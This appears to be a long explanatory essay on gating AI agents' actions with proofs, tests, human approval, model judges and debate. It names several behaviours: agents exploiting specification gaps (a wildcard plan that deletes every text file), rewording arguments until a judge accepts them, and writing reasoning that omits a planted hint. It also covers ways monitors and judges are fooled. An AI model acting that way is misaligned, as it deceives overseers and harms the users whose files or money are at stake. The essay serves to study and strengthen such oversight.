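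The Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) is closer to the original rule. It accepts a change only when tests show an improvement at a chosen level of confidence, and it divides a fixed error allowance among all the changes. With an allowance of 5%, it could assign 2.5% to the first change, 1.25% to the next, and so on. The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement would then stay below 5%, however many changes it tried. Hibbard (2015) had already proposed a similar substitute in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. When it is too hard to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, he suggests estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

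Statistical evidence requires many tests when harm is rare but serious. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000. If each failure loses 50,000 dollars, that rate would mean an average loss of 50 dollars per action, the same as in the worked example with no gate. Lowering this bound to 5 cents per action would take three million clean tests.

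Like SafeCommit's calibration, the bound can fail against an attacker who finds actions unlike those tested. A proof covers every case its model allows, including cases nobody thought to test. Giving up that coverage is reasonable for a coding agent in a sandbox, where people can throw away a bad version, but much riskier for an agent about to take control of a company's payments.

### Löb's theorem and successor agents

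An agent that requires proof before acting faces a further problem when handing over to a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in a formal system T, and must justify handing over to a faster agent that follows the same rule, also using T. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. The second step requires T to prove □*P* → *P*, where □*P* means "T proves *P*" and *P* might be "deleting this file is safe".

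In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about consistent and inconsistent systems alike, as long as they include enough arithmetic:

If T proves □*P* → *P*, then T proves *P*.

So T can prove that *P* is true if T proves it only when T can also prove *P* itself. The first agent can't approve the successor's decision to delete the file unless it can prove for itself that the deletion is safe, and the same is true of every other action the successor might take. It also can't adopt a T that proves □*P* → *P* for every *P*, because that T would prove it for "0 = 1" and then, by Löb's theorem, would prove that 0 = 1.

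Löb's argument uses a sentence Ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves Ψ, then *P*". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences guarantees that Ψ exists.

1. If T proves Ψ, it also proves that it proves Ψ. Since Ψ is equivalent to "if T proves Ψ, then *P*", T then proves *P*.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □Ψ → □*P*.
3. By assumption, T proves □*P* → *P*. It therefore proves □Ψ → *P*.
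4. That statement is equivalent to Ψ, so T proves Ψ.
5. By the first step, T proves *P*.

One way around the obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger system, with an extra axiom that T's proofs are reliable. That agent can then approve a successor that uses T. But the successor has no such axiom about T, so it can approve only an agent with a still weaker system. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, one for each level, none are left after ten generations.

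Hibbard argues more generally for defining AI systems with finite sets, to avoid the mathematical problems that infinite ones cause. In a finite world, a program could in principle settle any question by checking every case, but there are usually far too many cases for this to be practical.

The obstacle arises when an agent has to approve proofs that don't exist yet. A gate avoids it by checking each proof when it arrives. If the shop replaces its refund agent, the new agent's requests go through the same gate, and nobody has to prove anything about the new agent. Moon and Varshney's verified framework also avoids the obstacle, because its proof covers every action any model might choose.

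The problem returns if the agent may replace the gate. It would then have to prove that the new gate will accept only safe actions, which again requires T to prove that its own proofs are reliable. People can decide whether to replace the gate without such a proof, because they can trust a checker that has worked for years and that agrees with independently written checkers.

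## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a proof checker that has worked for years confirms only that a statement follows from its premises. If the statement leaves out something people care about, an agent can prove the statement and still do harm.

### Two files and a wildcard

Meijer's file-deletion example has this problem. The user wants only foo.txt and bar.txt deleted, but the tool accepts a pattern in place of a name. The agent plans one call with `*.txt`, which matches every text file in the folder, because that is shorter than two calls with names.

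Suppose the specification has two conditions: no file that matches the pattern remains after the tool runs, and foo.txt and bar.txt are gone at the end of the task. The proof takes one step, because both names match `*.txt` and so neither file remains after the call. The plan passes, and the user also loses every other text file in the folder.

The specification lacks a frame condition, which states what an action leaves unchanged. (John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty of specifying this in 1969 and called it the frame problem.) Meijer adds a frame condition to the tool, under which a file that doesn't match the pattern exists after the call if and only if it existed before. He writes that the `*.txt` plan then fails to verify, but it would still pass under the conditions he prints, because every text file matches `*.txt`. The task also needs a frame condition requiring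 that every file except foo.txt and bar.txt still exists at the end. The agent would then have to prove that notes.txt still exists after the plan runs, which is false.

The tool's frame condition is still necessary, because without it nobody can prove that the harmless plan works. In that plan, the agent deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt. The original specification allows the second call to restore foo.txt, so it rejected this plan even though it accepted the harmful one.

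The corrected version only requires the other files to exist, so an agent with an editing tool could still empty notes.txt and pass. Requiring their contents to stay the same would fix this, but it would also block the legitimate plan on any computer that records deletions in a log file, so whoever writes the specification has to decide what may change.

### A flight and a hotel on different dates

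Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Suppose the agent books a flight that lands in Lisbon on 12 June and a Lisbon hotel for three nights from 5 June. Both bookings fit the budget and the hotel has a good rating, so the gate accepts both proofs. The agent can also prove that it has booked everything on the contract's list, and collect its fee.

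Neither booking is wrong by itself, so the contract needs a clause that connects them, such as one requiring the first hotel night to be the date the flight lands. The agent needn't be malicious to find the gap. If rooms are cheaper in the first week of June and flights in the second, an agent that looks for the lowest price will tend to choose this trip.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a "formalizer" agent that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy them but that nobody would want. It could show the family the Lisbon trip before they sign. This seems a good idea, because people usually notice a bad example more easily than a missing clause. But the researchers have not tested it, and the family would still be exposed to any failure the formalizer didn't find.

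### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

Three of the seven assumptions behind Proof-Carrying Contracts connect the agent's proof to what really happens:

- **Coverage:** the tool's model includes everything that can happen to the recorded state while the tool runs.
- **Fidelity:** the records remain true of the world.
- **Adequacy:** if the records are true and satisfy the constraint, the world is safe in the sense that people meant.

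With C(*s*) for the constraint and Model(*a*, *s*, *t*) for the tool's model, as before, let Real(*a*, *s*, *t*) mean that call *a* can actually lead from state *s* to state *t*, and let True(*s*, *w*) mean that the records *s* correctly describe the world *w*. For any call the gate might run, the conditions are:

Coverage: Real(*a*, *s*, *t*) → Model(*a*, *s*, *t*)

Fidelity: if True(*s*, *w*) holds when *a* begins, it holds for the records and the world at every moment until *a* ends

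Adequacy: True(*s*, *w*) ∧ C(*s*) → Safe(*w*)

The agent's proof shows that the constraint holds for every outcome in the model. This means people are safe if the model includes every outcome that can occur (coverage), the records match the world (fidelity), and satisfying the constraint is enough to keep people safe (adequacy).

| Gap | With files | With travel | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
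| Coverage | The tool follows a link and deletes files in another folder | The booking tool adds a city tax that its model leaves out | The tool's developer |
| Fidelity | The records list foo.txt as temporary, but a colleague has since saved a report under that name | The hotel cancels a room that the records show as booked | Whoever runs the service or controls access to it |
| Adequacy | The constraint protects the other files' existence but not their contents | The flight and the hotel are a week apart | The people who agree on the constraint |

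Developers can close the coverage gap by making the model broader than necessary. But this makes it harder to prove that safe calls are safe, as when the deletion tool's model allowed foo.txt to come back.

Fidelity depends on what a record means. If "booked" means that the hotel sent a confirmation on Monday, the record stays true even if the hotel cancels on Tuesday. If it means that the hotel is holding the room now, the cancellation makes it false. The first meaning makes fidelity easy to achieve but adequacy harder, because a confirmation sent on Monday doesn't guarantee the family a room.

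A proof can establish part of adequacy. For example, if the family never spends more than the recorded commitments, and those never exceed 2,000 euros, then its spending stays within 2,000 euros. But no proof can show that a spending limit, a passport rule and a hotel rating are all that the family cares about. The six unsafe actions that got past the gate in the file-management test of *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* were adequacy failures, since the written conditions allowed them.

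Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record, before signing, who answers for each unproved assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if the assumption fails. If the payment provider's statement showed a charge above the agreed limit, the contract could automatically pay a refund from a reserve. This works for coverage and fidelity, where the parties can usually name a developer or a provider, but for adequacy they can name only themselves, and they may have little reason to protect anyone else. Two companies could agree on a contract that suits them both but harms their customers, and the gate would enforce it.

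### Bugs in verified systems

Distributed systems run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent when a machine or connection fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three that their developers had proved correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. They looked specifically for bugs in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, which the proofs covered, and found none there.

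| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Specification and its tests | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a duplicated request would take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program if a signal interrupted them |

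Most of the bugs in the connecting code were coverage failures. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but real networks lose and repeat messages, and a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a data item, and the server would then return the wrong values for other items. The IronFleet gap was an adequacy failure. A payment system with the same gap could pay an invoice twice without violating its specification.

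The study is also good evidence for proofs, because Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified systems. The faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines of code, and the researchers' testing toolkit for them detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are too few to say how often verified systems fail, but the pattern suggests that gate builders should concentrate testing on the tool models and the code around the checker.

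Commercial software has similar gaps. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes one in ZooKeeper, a service that programs use to coordinate with one another. ZooKeeper's protocol includes an action that happens in a single step, but for speed the code carries it out as several operations that can overlap with others. Checking a model that has only the single step will miss any bug caused by the overlap. The paper also covers specifications for projects such as MongoDB and etcd, and describes such gaps as common.

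Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports problems in programs based on Raft, even though Raft has a formal specification. Verdi uses the same protocol. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding the limits of proofs, but it estimates that such programs would have "many orders of magnitude more bugs" without a specification.

### Errors in translating policies

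Most policies are written in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formal language before an agent can prove anything about them. Language models increasingly do this work. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists mistakes the models make: misusing the formal language, making a claim stronger than the original, covering only the common cases, and leaving parts out. Some sentences also have no single correct translation. "Refunds are available within 14 days" could mean 14 days from purchase or from delivery, and only the shop can say which it meant.

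A proof language catches few of these errors, because it checks whether a formula is well formed, not whether it means the right thing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems that translate statements into Lean for both. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by the paper's own agent, but only 57.7% of its translations also passed a test of whether they kept the original meaning. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 of the 29.5 points between those figures to real translation errors, so more than a quarter of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong. Letting the agent revise its work using Lean's error messages helped more than anything else, but nearly half of the extra translations that Lean then accepted failed the test of meaning.

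Newer models seem to do better. The test's AI judge rejected 54 translations by two later models, but a review found real translation errors in only four of them. However, the translated statements weren't policies, which raise additional problems.

Kaewsawee and colleagues measured some of these. On their own university's policies, their system told duties, permissions and prohibitions apart with 86.9% accuracy. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.37 out of 1, and for permissions alone it was 0.04. Leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the system treats "shall" as the sign of a duty. "The tenant shall be entitled to sublet" can therefore become a duty to sublet. A gate that required proof of permission wouldn't catch this error, since every duty is also permitted, but an agent that tried to fulfil its duties might sublet a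 flat that the tenant wanted to live in.

The researchers expect to fix this by giving the system a vocabulary list for each field. On 15 rules from EU data-protection law, such a list raised exact matches with the required property names from 1 to 11. Choosing the right name is a different task from recognising a permission, so this result only weakly supports the fix. People make these mistakes too. The researchers had to correct 12 of their own reference labels, including two that marked "may not" as a permission.

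*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to look for translation errors without a correct answer to compare with. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A program checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. In tests on Texas transport and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, an automatic comparison of the texts found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed.

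The check is useful, but it can miss an error in the first step. If the model turns "14 days" into "14 working days", the English version will probably include "working days" too, and the second formula will match the first. A shop manager who read the English version could catch the mistake without knowing formal logic.

### Can proof secure powerful AI?

Researchers disagree about whether proofs could also control AI systems far more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that they could, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces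 a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The best argument for requiring proofs is that their usual advantage over tests matters most against adversaries, because a clever attacker, or an AI that behaves well only during tests, may exploit an input that the testers missed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the framework's most substantive critics. Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified the design of a computer on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. Dickson thinks adequate models of biology are far out of reach. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to predict its effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered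 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro replies that under the plan for DNA synthesis, a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would make only those, so the plan never depended on predicting harm. This is default-deny again, and it answers the objection about simulating bodies. But the board still has to judge which sequences are safe, a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval, and the gate doesn't restrict machines that lack it.

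The framework's defenders also point out that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if it errs by including too many possibilities. A self-driving car's model can include every other driver braking as hard as physics allows, without predicting what any of them will do. The critics answer that in complicated settings such a model would have to include so many outcomes that no useful action could be proved safe. In a comment on the response to critiques, one of them asks how anyone could model human psychology this way, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. That objection looks right for now, since nobody has done either.

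Hibbard goes further and argues that people can't adequately describe their values by any set of rules, so AI systems should learn them statistically. If that is true, nobody can write a complete specification of good behaviour, but this is much less of a problem for a gate that only has to stop an agent from deleting other people's files.

A weaker objection comes from a commenter on the same response, who supports monitoring AI systems while they run but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model no longer fits the world.

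Much of the disagreement stems from whether engineers designed the thing being modelled. They can build a payment system or a chip to match its model, and simplify it if the proof is too hard, but they can't do that with a cell or a voter. Even for software, it is easier to prove that a program will withstand attacks than that it will never harm another system, because the second proof needs a model of every system the program might reach.

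### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

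The programme has since stopped a planned effort to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification.

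Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The approach has already succeeded in that field. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people aboard.

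The change is a partial concession to the critics, since models fit software best and Hatfield-Dodds also supports verification there. Ammann still aims to cover physical systems, and the plan includes power grids and medical devices as later applications. But the programme has yet to show that a gatekeeper can contain a powerful AI whose actions affect people in ways that nobody can model.

Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore paying for tools that help people audit specifications by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a specification could help decide which risks it allows.

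## Justifications that must be judged by a reader

Suppose the shop refunds late returns "if the delay was not the customer's fault". A laptop arrives on day 15 of a 14-day return period, and the customer blames a couriers' strike. Certificates can establish the date and the strike, but the customer could have posted the laptop a week earlier, and no formula can determine whether that makes the delay their fault. The same is true of whether a message is fair to the person it describes, or whether a treatment suits a patient who dreads its side effects. In such cases the agent can offer an argument in words, but a reader has to judge it, so the gate is only as reliable as that reader.

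### People who approve too much

Many agents leave the decision to their users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, which makes people click "Allow" without reading, as Meijer observed.

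A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of all requests, and someone who never reads them accepts 100%. Both accept more than 97%, so that figure doesn't show whether users are paying attention. We need to know how many of the dangerous requests they reject, and the only practical way to measure that is to plant some.

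Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one permission request partway through a session, and 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline looks like fatigue, but even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to find that people review badly, since it was about to replace their approval with an automatic check. Still, if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

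Apart from fatigue, reviewers face requests that are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give them enough information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common kind of request, a bare one-line command, is also among the least informative.

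Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A tool that inferred what they wanted from their past approvals would therefore get it wrong. Some users seem to supervise the agent instead of approving each action. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

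Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run single actions. Some plan rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A gate that relies on human judgment should therefore request approval rarely and describe what the action will do instead of printing the command.

### Models as judges

Anthropic's automatic check is a language model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the model missed, though a careful expert might catch many more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

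The model did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The model also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A formal rule can't settle whether someone's words cover an action.

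Model judges appear most accurate when they are given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to judge a proposed answer to each of 600 difficult questions, and gave them the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. But for 553 of the questions, a verdict counted as right if it was the one that at least 90% of the judges' own votes supported, so a mistake they all shared would have counted as right. On the other 47 questions, replacing one model with another changed 36.5% of the verdicts.

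Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistake. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, some erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. Wrong rejections are much less serious in a gate, because blocking an acceptable action usually does less harm than allowing a harmful one. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers to legal questions had a suitable balance of errors, passing about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong and failing 15% of those they considered right. However, there is no official answer to a question such as whether a customer was at fault.

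*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested judges without such an answer. The experiment deleted the second half of the last message in medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing, or ask for it, instead of giving confident advice. Four models and two independent clinicians then judged 50 of the replies.

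| Judge | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Clinician G | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Clinician O | 52% |

The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the replies, so whether a model is too lenient depends partly on which clinician we believe. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, who rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four approved. The sample is small, but a hospital that used one of these models to approve replies would probably be applying a more lenient standard than some of its own doctors would accept.

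Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same errors. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when their errors are identical. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models tend to fail on the same cases, and in one of its comparisons the combined verdict of three models never beat the most accurate single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that judges' votes were not independent. One of its stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers.

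How well a model judges an argument can also depend on who wrote it. *BenGER* (2026) tested the grading of German legal reasoning and found that a model judge's marks were close enough to an expert's to replace a human reviewer on answers written by people, but not on answers written by models. This suggests that a model judge may be unreliable in a gate, where an AI agent writes the arguments. An agent can also keep rewording its argument until the judge accepts it.

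### The appointed expert

Proof-Carrying Contracts lets a formal proof include such judgments. For the travel contract, a fixed model with a fixed prompt rates hotels from photos and reviews, although Ciliberto and colleagues would also allow a human reviewer. They call this appointed judge an expert, and its verdict counts as the truth, so a program only has to check the recorded number.

Because this settles who decides and how, the family can't reject a hotel afterward by claiming that the rating was wrong, and the agency can't switch to a more generous judge. Recording each verdict also stops the agent from asking until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose the expert's ratings vary, so that it gives a bad hotel 7 or more one time in ten. An agent that could ask five times would get at least one passing rating 41% of the time, compared with 10% if the first rating stands.

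The agent can still ask about other bad hotels. If it submits ten, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. It might also resubmit the same hotel with new photos, since the recorded rating applies only when both the hotel and the evidence are the same. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest limiting repeated attempts, specifying what evidence the expert receives, and testing the expert beforehand on borderline and deliberately misleading cases.

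The verdict can still be wrong. A hotel can write its description to get a high score from the model, and a proof that relies on the resulting 8 will be valid even if the rooms are damp. The family and the agency have agreed to accept such errors, much as people who sign an arbitration clause agree to accept the arbitrator's decision. A person described in an unfair message never agreed to the expert, so that defence doesn't apply to them.

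### Stated reasons and real ones

An agent's argument may also have little to do with why it chose the action. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this text often isn't an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally take it as one. In one experiment from 2025, researchers planted an answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

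In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It produced a calculation that ended in 4, with an intermediate value of 0.8. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it had started from the 4 and chosen 0.8 to fit. Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem, and both models in the first experiment are old. The experiments still show that a detailed, sensible-looking argument can leave out what decided the answer.

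Other research finds that explanations are informative. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and model judges predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that improved prediction is the right test of whether an explanation is faithful. According to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. These findings are compatible with the planted-answer results, because an explanation can improve predictions on the whole and still omit a decisive factor in a particular case.

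Asking a model to explain its decision does not reliably produce a faithful explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models what minimal change to the input would have changed their decision, and found their answers either uninformative or misleading. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), prompting a model to first identify the important evidence made its explanations more like a person's but less faithful. A gate that required well-organised reasons might therefore produce arguments that were more convincing but revealed less about why the model chose the action.

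### When the real reason matters

Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a formal proof need not describe how the agent chose the action. If an agent picks a hotel only because it came first in a list, its proof that the booking fits the budget is just as valid.

The same holds for an argument in words if the reader can check every premise and they are enough to justify the action. Suppose the agent excuses the late laptop because of the customer's flattery but cites the strike as its reason. If the strike happened and the shop excuses every delay during a strike, the refund is still correct.

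Most arguments in words don't meet the second condition. An argument for a treatment might make five true points in its favour but leave out that the patient takes another drug that reacts badly with it. A reader who checks all five points will find nothing wrong. A reader who knew that an advertisement had prompted the recommendation would at least know to look for missing drawbacks. But the harm comes from the omission, and a sincere agent can leave things out too. Having someone search for reasons against the action is therefore more useful than demanding that the agent be candid.

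The agent's real reasons also matter when the harm lies in a pattern of decisions. Suppose the agent accepts late returns from customers with some surnames and refuses them from others, citing a true and relevant fact each time. Each decision has an acceptable justification, but customers are treated unequally. A gate that checks one argument at a time can't detect this. The shop could detect it by changing only the surname in a request and seeing whether the decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same method to test explanations: if changing one factor changes the decision, a faithful explanation should mention that factor.

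Anthropic has a model judge Claude Code's actions from the user's messages and the agent's commands, without seeing the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The company wanted to prevent the agent from persuading the judge to make a bad decision, and in its tests the judge did worse when it could read this extra material. Permission therefore has to come from what the user wrote. However, the judge can lack facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the judge can't check whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. A certificate from the system that runs the jobs would supply the missing fact without showing the judge the agent's arguments.

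### Assurance cases

Where the agent does have to argue, a fixed structure makes the argument easier to check. Safety engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has a certain property, with evidence for each condition that the argument relies on. The author divides a main claim into smaller claims, and divides those again until each has its own support. Engineers usually write them for whole systems, and some regulators require them, but a gate could use a short template for a single action. A case for giving a patient an antibiotic might look like this:

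| Claim | Support | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has an infection that the drug treats | Signed laboratory result | Yes |
| The patient has no recorded allergy to the drug | Signed medical record | Yes |
| The dose is right for the patient's weight | Arithmetic | Yes |
| The patient would accept the likely side effects | Notes of a conversation | No |
| These points are enough to justify the treatment | A doctor's judgment | No |

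The structure leaves the doctor two questions to judge instead of the whole treatment. It also shows which record to check again if something changes. The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a case can have excellent evidence for every claim it lists and still omit a claim about the patient's other drugs.

Ciliberto and colleagues would label each condition in such a case by how the parties deal with it. The parties can prove the condition, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails with tests or monitoring, or openly accept that risk. In their example, the parties accept the risk that the protections they agreed on are incomplete. Stating this openly shows a reader where the case may fail, but the person who wrote the case will find it hard to notice what it leaves out.

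### Debate

An opponent has more reason to look for flaws in a justification. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each gets a reward if it convinces the judge. When one makes a long argument, the other picks a step to dispute, and they argue about that step alone. They repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. A gate could work the same way, with one model arguing for the treatment and another against it. If the patient takes a drug that reacts badly with the treatment, the opponent would only have to name that drug.

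The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) provides some evidence for this. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two models that could read them argued and quoted passages. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. However, a single quotation could often settle these debates.

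In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder case, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a flaw without knowing where the flaw is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but also be unable to find the flaw.

Suppose one side in a dispute claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest side knows the claim is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding any of them. But finding a factor might take longer than anyone can wait, so the honest side can't say which of the 1,000 assertions is false. If only one is false, a judge who picks an assertion at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. Here the honest side could show the judge the test, but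 in a dispute about medicine, an opponent may have good grounds for doubting a conclusion and no such short demonstration.

Default-deny offers a partial defence, because the judge can refuse any action whose argument contains an unverified step. But honest arguments about difficult questions also contain unverified steps, and the judge can't tell these arguments from obfuscated ones. The gate would be safe, but it would block many good actions.

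### The prover and the estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover must then say which estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the claims whose estimate it disputed.

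In the example of the 1,000 ranges, the estimator gives each assertion a probability of 99.9%. If we treat the assertions as independent, the probability that all 1,000 are true is only about 37%, so the judge isn't convinced that the number is prime. To convince the judge, the prover has to show that the estimates are too low.

Each challenge is like a bet at the estimator's odds. The prover gains 0.001 points if the range has no factor and loses 0.999 if it has one. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is breaks even on average (0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0), so it gains nothing from its obfuscated argument. If the prover does know, the proposal relies on an estimator of similar ability also being able to learn where the factor is.

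The same example shows why the result needs an assumption. Suppose the number is prime and the prover is honest. The estimator is only slightly uncertain about each range, but over 1,000 ranges this uncertainty lowers its probability for the conclusion to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. An argument is stable if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

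An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable. Suppose a treatment is justified if at least five of nine independent studies are sound. If each study has a 90% probability of being sound, the treatment is more than 99.8% likely to be justified, and this remains true if the estimator lowers each probability to 89%. A long chain in which every step must hold is usually unstable. Mathematical proofs are such chains, but a program can check every step. Nobody has shown that most practical arguments about fairness or treatment have enough independent support to be stable.

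The guarantee is a theorem about the two models' optimal play, so it also depends on training that leads them to play that way. It assumes that whoever judges the last, smallest claims gets them right, but 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when their task was about that small, judging a single command on a screen.

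## The burden of proof in law and public policy

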